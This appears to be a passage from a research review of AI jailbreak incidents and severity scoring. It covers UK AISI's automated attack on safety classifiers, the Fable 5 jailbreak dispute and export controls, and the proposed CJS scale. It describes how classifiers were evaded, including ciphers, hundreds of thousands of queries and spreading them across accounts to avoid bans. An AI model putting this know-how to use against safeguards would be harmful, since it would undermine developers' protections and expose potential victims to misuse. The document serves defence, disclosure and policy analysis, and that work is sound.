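AISI published the rest because other developers protecting AI systems with similar classifiers, not just the two companies, might need to prepare for such an attack. The usual case for waiting until a developer has fixed a flaw was also weaker. AISI describes its method as a general way of improving attacks, so a company could block the jailbreaks the method had already produced and still be vulnerable to new ones.

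Publishing the method helped attackers somewhat, but probably didn't give them a quick route to a jailbreak. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested safeguards for Anthropic before Fable 5's release, later spent about five days trying the method on Opus 4.8 protected by safeguards much like Fable 5's. The testers got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. The companies' new defences may have stopped them, or five days may have been too short.

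AISI's main defensive recommendation was batch-level monitoring, which searches traffic as a whole for suspicious patterns. Its attack made about 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and 800,000 to OpenAI's. A classifier that judges each exchange separately can't take account of the thousands of similar requests it has already blocked. AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated blocked requests. An attacker could try to avoid a ban by spreading the queries over many accounts, which is a reason to monitor activity across accounts.

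AISI also advises developers to use several layers of defence, so that getting past one classifier is not enough. OpenAI describes such a system for GPT-5.6, in which classifiers can stop an answer while the model is writing it, other automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and the company can restrict or ban the accounts involved.

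## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak report that took a model offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and shut it off for every customer that Friday night. Between those dates, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its safeguards, and word of their report reached the White House. The US government responded with export controls. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as the first export controls used against a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a retrained classifier.

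### The launch and a disputed jailbreak

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Models of this class are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April, Anthropic released the first one only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, but it made Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, available to everyone.

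When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch. An outside partner also sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

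Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have "liberated" the model. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. People have long been able to coax language models into continuing after a refusal, but this does not switch off the classifiers, which run separately and cover the most dangerous subjects.

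Anthropic was judging a claim about its own product, and outsiders could not easily check its conclusion. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, professional testers had trouble telling when a weaker model was answering in Fable 5's place.

### How Amazon's finding reached the government

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and was one of the first Glasswing partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of its role. Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing the new model, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response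 to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's.

Other accounts suggest the contact was less accidental. Nolan cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

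Accounts of Friday differ too. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

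The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The vetted Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5, although the dispute was about safeguards that Mythos 5 doesn't have. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that were never meant for publicly accessible AI systems.

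Officials already distrusted Anthropic, so it is hard to say how much the jailbreak influenced the decision. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic had later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Semafor's sources said officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access, but Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

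The release's timing may have added to the friction. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary security review for the most capable models. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* points out that Anthropic welcomed the order but released Fable 5 before the review process was in place.

### What the researchers had found

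Amazon's report stayed private during the dispute, so the public knew its contents only through people who had read it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the vulnerabilities were in at least four programs. GeekWire quotes him calling the information "still a long way from dangerous".

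A proof of concept is code that demonstrates an exploit. It can show an attacker how to break in, but it also helps defenders work out how to protect their systems. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought the ability to write such code was what had alarmed the White House. He added in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack without human help, and that Amazon was not claiming Fable 5 could find all the security bugs in something as large as the Linux kernel.

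Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, to read the report. She also sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for her company, Luta Security, she wrote that the test code contained flaws that were either publicly catalogued or planted by the researchers. In her view, the requests that worked were ordinary defensive ones, and the researchers still had to do several steps by hand. She concluded that they had seen the model do the most valuable thing it can do for defenders and had not bypassed a guardrail.

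Anthropic also checked whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tried, including its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass gave attackers no Mythos-level uplift. Uplift is what an attacker gains from a jailbroken model beyond the tools already available.

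The comparison is good evidence about the flaws in the report, but known and planted flaws are a poor test of how much the technique could unlock. If weaker models can also find a flaw, finding it doesn't show whether the bypass unlocks abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Testing that would require trying the technique on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test. Like other successful attacks, Amazon's set only a lower bound on how much help an attacker could get from the model.

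### Two views of the same finding

The day after the shutdown, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, set out the administration's case in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks found this inconsistent in a company that presents itself as safety-first and had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate such a weapon.

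Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios there had been a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. The source said none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic had given its own view on Friday night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed involved a few minor, known flaws. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind, and that developers could hardly release new models if each one justified recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users.

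Officials and Anthropic judged the jailbreak against different baselines. Officials considered what Mythos can do and treated any gap in the safeguards as a possible route to those capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because none had passed the level that Mythos set. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had actually produced, all of which weaker models could also provide.

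The officials had some reason for caution, since a narrow jailbreak can be widened. UK AISI's testers had needed only about two more days to extend theirs from single questions to some steps of longer tasks. But if the possibility of a wider jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no company could sell a model of this class to the public, because nobody knows how to make one fully resistant to jailbreaks.

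The charge that Amodei refused to fix the flaw is only partly fair. Anthropic could not realistically have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the model was the only way to meet the deadline. But it could have paused access voluntarily while it investigated, and it chose not to.

Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Stamos organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, even though other models could reproduce the finding. They asked the government to lift the controls, base any future rules on scientific evaluations, and give developers time to repair flaws.

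The signatories knew these models from daily use, but Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the report. She had read it, but Anthropic had chosen her for the job. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Some supporters of tighter regulation were also critical. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, but he wanted clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether national security was the real motive in this case.

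### The repair and its price

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the company says what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts used to calculate this figure or any results for variations on the technique. KataGo's defenders also had little trouble stopping attacks they had already seen, but then lost to new versions of them.

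Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish a figure for the increase. Moussouris had warned in June that any attempt at a fix would only weaken the model for defence, and she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened. She argued that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so those that most need help will often get a weaker model's answer.

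It is unclear how much security the repair added. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. An attacker looking for flaws like those in the report therefore loses little, as long as Opus 4.8 agrees to answer. The repair would mainly help against someone using the technique to find flaws that only Fable 5 can find, and nobody has publicly shown that the technique can do this.

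### The safety margin

After the model came back online, Anthropic published a list of the cyber requests that its classifiers should and should not block. Much of the list covers dual-use work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

| Type of request | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
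| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic described what Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do as routine defensive work. That description fits most of what is publicly known about the report, but it fits the exploit demonstration less clearly. Anthropic says that it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically, yet the model once produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The code may have been harmless, since weaker models could write it too, but it was close to something the classifiers should have stopped.

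Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this extra zone the safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin larger than in any earlier launch. To see how this helps against jailbreaks, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, those scoring 60 or more are dangerous, and the classifier blocks everything from 30 upwards. A jailbreak that disguises a request and lowers its score by 20 points will get a request rated 45 through, because it now scores 25. A dangerous request rated 70 will still score 50 and be blocked. Without the margin, the classifier would block only from 60 upwards, and the same disguise would let the dangerous request through.

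Real jailbreaks may lower some scores more than others, so a wide margin doesn't guarantee protection. A wide margin also makes the word "jailbreak" less informative, because someone can get past the classifier and receive only what Anthropic would have been willing to provide. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this minor kind.

### Other layers and the 30-day record

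Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, restricts access to the less guarded version, and searches past traffic for signs of misuse. It calls this combination defence in depth. The company expects some jailbreaks to succeed, so it tries to keep them narrow or hard to find and to shut them down quickly.

Anthropic stores all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can search past traffic, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud service. It can use the records to find attacks spread over many requests, like UK AISI's automated one, and harmless requests that it blocked by mistake. Anthropic has promised not to train models on the data, to log all human access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

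Customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it offered businesses an alternative that it says is as private as keeping no data. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company can still police malicious use under this alternative.

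### What the government concluded and what Anthropic promised

Researchers from CAISI, the US government's testing body, tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that the researchers agree both versions are "extraordinarily strong", including the one Amazon had got past, but it gives no measurements. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

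Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the restrictions. In a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). His department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

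Anthropic's own list of promises is more specific:

- Before the broad release of a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify officials, and share the new safeguards so that the government can test them independently.
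- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for the most advanced models.

More testing before release would not necessarily have prevented the June crisis. Anthropic had already worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had known the release date and raised no objection. The promise to report significant jailbreaks is more relevant, but someone must decide which are significant, and Anthropic had considered this one minor. The company has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened a HackerOne channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks.

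It is also unclear how the changes addressed foreign access, which was the legal basis of the directive. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that nobody had explained what Anthropic had done about foreign access. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. By then, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers at the government's request.

### What the route of disclosure changed

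Amazon told Anthropic first, which is how coordinated disclosure usually begins, but there was no embargo. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent. The repaired model was ready 18 days after the directive, so the 45 days that CERT/CC allows for a software flaw would have been more than enough. An embargo is riskier when a technique is simple, though, because other people may find it before the repair is ready. Without pressure from officials, Anthropic might also have decided that a borderline finding didn't justify blocking more harmless requests, and an embargo alone would then not have led to a repair.

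Unlike an outside researcher, the government could take the model away from its users. But export controls restrict who may use a technology and don't address how well its safeguards work. Officials could approve exemptions for particular users, as they did for some US organisations on 26 June, but by then those defenders had gone two weeks without Mythos 5.

Who reported the problem seems to have mattered a great deal. Pliny the Liberator published a claim with screenshots, and Anthropic answered it through a spokesperson. Amazon had access to senior officials and a reputation that Sacks could cite, so its private report had far greater consequences. But officials may also have considered other claims, since CyberScoop reported that another researcher's jailbreak had alarmed them too.

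Because the report reached officials privately, outside experts could not check how serious the jailbreak was before the government acted. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce a reported jailbreak and test it on models across the industry before the government decides on a response. A basic version of this need not take long, since by Friday night Anthropic had established that GPT-5.5 could match what Anthropic had seen in the report.

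The episode may also make companies and researchers less willing to report flaws. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Researchers have a similar reason to hesitate if reporting one narrow flaw can lead to every user losing access to a model. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

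## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about Amazon's finding partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

Developers don't expect to stop every jailbreak, so a severity scale helps them choose which to deal with first, as software companies do with ordinary flaws. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026).

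### Four scores and a total

Under the CJS draft, a grader scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
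| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

The grader scores capability gain by whether the output would help an experienced hacker or only a novice, and ease of weaponization by how skilled the attacker must be at handling language models. A jailbreak that produces excellent exploits but works only for someone who has spent years jailbreaking models would score high on capability gain and low on ease. When scoring ease, the grader assumes the attacker already knows the technique, so the difficulty of finding it counts only under discoverability.

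Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs enough expertise to pick out those two, and someone with that expertise needs the model less.

The grader adds the four scores and assigns a level based on the total, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which is CJS-4, and of getting a model to produce a harmless database attack that appears in common tutorials, which is CJS-0.

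Graders can raise this calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because a narrow, unreliable technique has revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another one. The rule lets graders respond to dangers that the four axes miss. It also stops developers from arguing a high total down afterwards, although they can still dispute the scores that go into it.

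### Log4Shell before and after

If a jailbreak gives no capability gain, the grader stops and scores it CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Anthropic explains the reasoning using the example of Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used piece of Java software.

Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but the grader would still have added the scores for ease and discoverability. The grader could then have raised the level because the flaw was new, critical and present in so much software.

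Now suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and uses it to find Log4Shell. Every scanner already detects the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the score differs because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

A CJS level is therefore valid only for the date of the assessment. The level may not be lowered within a single assessment, but a later assessment can use a new baseline and result in a lower level.

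The stop rule can conflict with one of the grounds for raising a level. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing by itself may still be dangerous in combination with something else, and a grader who stops at zero might never check for that.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Capability gain also depends on how well the model works while jailbroken. An attacker may have to disguise a request so heavily that the model gives worse answers, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. If M is the model's usual score on some task, t is the share lost to the jailbreak and B is the best the attacker could do with other tools, the gain is roughly

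(1 − t) × M − B

Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an attacker can answer 65 using other tools. If a jailbreak lowers the model's score by a third, the model answers about 53 correctly, so the attacker would do better with the other tools. If it lowers the score by only 8 per cent, the model answers about 74 correctly, nine more than the attacker could get with the other tools.

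*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this tax for 28 jailbreaks. Most came from Anthropic's bug bounties and professional red-teamers, and 19 used some kind of cipher. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied the jailbreaks to five Claude models answering harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the most successful, since a determined attacker would do the same.

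When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its usual score. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent when the researchers let it think for as long as possible. Much of the difference came from ciphers that only the stronger models could decode. Even while jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets of questions than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

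The most worrying result came from the automated attack that UK AISI had announced in February. Zhu and colleagues used it to send 25 harmful biology requests to the three models that Anthropic protects with Constitutional Classifiers. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the requests got past the classifiers, and the models lost less than 5 per cent of their usual scores. Making the attack better at evading the classifiers did not make the answers worse. The elaborate ciphers that got past the classifiers reduced the models' ability by about a third, and most of the other jailbreaks rarely got through.

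So a grader can't assume that a complicated jailbreak gives poor results. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers assume a jailbreak doesn't reduce a model's ability unless they have tested that particular model, jailbreak and task.

The results are less informative about the cyberattacks that CJS covers. The jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, a selection of them reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40 per cent. A serious cyberattack is usually a long task of this kind. But UK AISI found that its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 did not seem to make that model any worse at hacking, so jailbreaks won't necessarily reduce a model's performance in cyberattacks by 40 per cent.

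### Other ways to divide up severity

A few days before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed four axes of its own for the US government to use.

| CNAS axis | Least serious | Most serious | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works for one prompt | Works for many prompts in several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | Single question and answer | Long tasks carried out as an agent | None |
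| Unlocks | Minor or already available abilities | Severe harm that was otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | Only one sophisticated team can use it | The prompt itself is public | Discoverability, partly ease of weaponization |

CNAS doesn't combine the axes into one score. It wants officials to match their response to the assessment. The options include blocking a single jailbreak, repairing the safeguards more broadly, checking users' identities and cutting off public access. If a jailbreak has already spread, officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

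The two schemes would rank some findings differently. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on cyber requests in general, which would put it at or near the top for breadth under CJS. It would be in the middle of CNAS's universality axis, because a jailbreak must work in several unrelated fields to reach the top.

AISI's work on Fable 5 shows why depth matters. When the testers extended their jailbreak from single questions to parts of longer attacks, it moved clearly up CNAS's depth axis. CJS would reflect this progress only indirectly, if the grader decided that the model was now doing more of the attacker's work or giving more expert help.

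Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0, since weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. CNAS would place it low on unlocks for the same reason, but officials would still have to assess the other three axes. They might be concerned about diffusion, because the requests that worked were ordinary ones that many people could have made. If a CJS grader got as far as scoring ease of weaponization, the manual steps that Katie Moussouris described would lower the finding's score.

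In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a third scheme. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as a CVSS-style rating system that considers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match three of Anthropic's axes. If graders used only these three, a jailbreak known to one trusted tester would get the same rating as an identical one posted online. There is a case for that, because a secret technique can become public overnight without becoming more powerful, but a developer deciding what to repair this week needs to know whether attackers already have it.

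0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for generative AI, also considers how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, which none of these axes directly counts. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, taking into account the range of models and vendors affected, the range of subjects and the danger of the output. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models is harder to contain than one that works on a single model, even if both give the attacker the same help.

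### Is it sound to add the scores?

CJS scores are ordinal, meaning that a 3 is worse than a 2 but not by any measured amount. Adding them treats a step on one axis as equal to a step on any other. Two invented jailbreaks show the difficulty:

| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level attacks, technique kept secret | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
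| Slight help for novices, fairly easy to find | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The two jailbreaks get the same level wherever Anthropic draws the boundaries between levels, but the tie depends on how the steps are numbered. If capability gain were scored 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, the steps would stay in the same order and the totals would be 11 and 7. The grader could use discretion to raise the first jailbreak above the second, but would then be relying on judgment where the formula had failed.

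Addition does make sense if the scores behave like logarithms. Suppose one step on any axis multiplies the expected harm by the same factor, k. With scores a, b, c and d, the harm is then proportional to

k^a × k^b × k^c × k^d = k^(a+b+c+d)

and the total is the right thing to look at. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind, since it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit".

This reading also explains why only capability gain needs a stop rule. A score of 0 contributes a factor of k^0, or 1, which leaves the rest of the product unchanged. That is reasonable for breadth, where 0 still means one vulnerability, and for discoverability, where 0 means the technique is hard to obtain but exists. But a capability gain of 0 means the attacker gets nothing new, and without the stop rule the other three scores could still add up to a serious rating.

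The weak point is the assumption that every step has the same effect. Anthropic offers no evidence that making a jailbreak one step easier to find multiplies the harm as much as making it one step more powerful. Past incidents could help test this, but few publicly known jailbreaks have measured consequences.

CVSS has had a related problem for years. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that fixing software flaws in order of CVSS severity was no better than picking them at random. One reason is that the score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision framework called SSVC, in which priority depends partly on exploitation and exposure. By analogy, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less urgent than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems,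 but CJS rates both the same unless a grader intervenes.

Publishing the four scores along with the total would show readers whether a jailbreak rated CJS-2 was powerful but secret or weak but widely known.

### Which tools count as the baseline

The choice of baseline can matter more than all the other scores combined, because it determines whether the capability gain is zero. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that how to choose one "remains an open question" and suggests that companies might benefit from a common approach.

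Other AI models are the hardest part of the baseline to define. Suppose five companies sell models that can all write a certain kind of dangerous exploit but refuse to, and someone jailbreaks one of them. The capability gain is zero if the baseline is what the other four models are able to do, but it may be large if the baseline is what an attacker could get from them without a jailbreak. Under the first baseline, all five models could be jailbroken in turn and every report would be marked informational.

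Anthropic's draft could support either approach. It defines capability gain relative to the tools an attacker already has access to, which favours the stricter test. But when Anthropic explains which vulnerabilities Fable 5 may look for, it refers to what other widely available models are capable of finding. A grader could resolve this by running the actual request on those models with their safeguards on. Any that answer belong in the baseline, as does any model that anyone can download and strip of its refusals.

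Even with a well-chosen baseline, a comparison can miss what a technique makes possible if the task is too easy. Known flaws like those in Amazon's report can cause this problem, so a grader would need to test harder examples before giving the technique a score of zero.

### Developers grading their own models

A developer has an interest in a low score, because a high one could mean an urgent repair, more blocked customers, or another call from the government. The floor rule offers little protection against this bias, since the developer can keep the level down by choosing a generous baseline at the start.

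Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies dispute the severity of findings even when they come from Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the same companies before release. In one of its bounties, Anthropic judges jailbreaks by its "sole criteria and discretion", according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* page. Such discretion is normal when a company is spending its own money, but it is a poor basis for a rating that governments rely on.

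Developers need to be involved in the scoring because they can run the technique on a version of the model without safeguards and search their records for signs that anyone else has used it. People who report jailbreaks also have a stake in the score, since a higher rating can bring them a larger payment and more attention.

CAISI and the National Security Agency, which CNAS would put in charge, are better placed than any single developer to compare several companies' models. But the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute, so people wouldn't necessarily trust its grades more than Anthropic's.

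Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards group, ideally the one developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System at the software-security foundation OWASP. That project's founding members include the article's author and people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency. Such a group would reduce each company's influence without removing it. It could also maintain the list of baseline tools, so that a developer under pressure would not be choosing its own comparison.

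### Would the scale work for biology?

Anthropic wrote the scale for cyberattacks, and several of its assumptions would fail for biological weapons. The highest capability score goes to jailbreaks that help experts, but much of the worry in biology is about people with little expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) includes the danger that AI could make known threats easier to create. A jailbreak that led a novice through work an expert could already do might get a modest score under CJS and still be extremely dangerous.

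Ease of weaponization would also need a new definition. In a cyberattack, the model can write the code and sometimes run it, so prompting is a fair share of the attacker's total effort. A biological attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill after the model had answered every question. Under the current definition, a jailbreak that worked on the first try would score high for ease even though most of the attacker's work remained.

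The Log4Shell reasoning is even harder to apply to biology. When a software flaw becomes public, defenders can scan for it and install a repair, which is one reason Anthropic is willing to let Fable 5 find flaws that other models can find. Publishing a dangerous biological method doesn't give defenders an equivalent repair. An attacker may learn nothing new from a jailbreak that reveals a method that is already public, but defenders gain little from it too, so there is less reason to let the model answer.

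Capability gain would also be much harder to measure for a biological jailbreak. A tester can run an exploit against a copy of the target and see whether it works. Nobody can safely do that with a biological weapon, which is why Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions and assumed that the results would carry over. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cautions that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce an advanced laboratory. Graders would have to estimate capability gain, the most important of the four scores, from indirect evidence, and under the CJS rules an estimate of zero would end the assessment.

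## Reporting a jailbreak to the company that made the model

In 2023, there was no agreed way to report a jailbreak to the company that made the model. Two research teams found flaws in ChatGPT that year and made different choices about disclosure.

Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in July 2023. They had built a method that automatically jailbreaks publicly downloadable models, and some of the resulting jailbreaks also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. They told the companies before publishing, but their paper doesn't say how long before. They released the code that generates the attacks, arguing that the method was simple and any determined team would have found it anyway.

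Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues followed the customs of software security more closely. On 11 July 2023 they found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days before publishing the attack on 28 November in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

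The flaws were handled differently partly because one was easier to fix. The data leak affected one company's product, and that company could block the particular trick within 90 days. Zou's code could keep producing new jailbreaks after companies had blocked the old ones, so an ordinary embargo would not have ended with a repair. But this also meant the code was likely to stay useful to attackers for longer.

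### What 264 companies' policies cover

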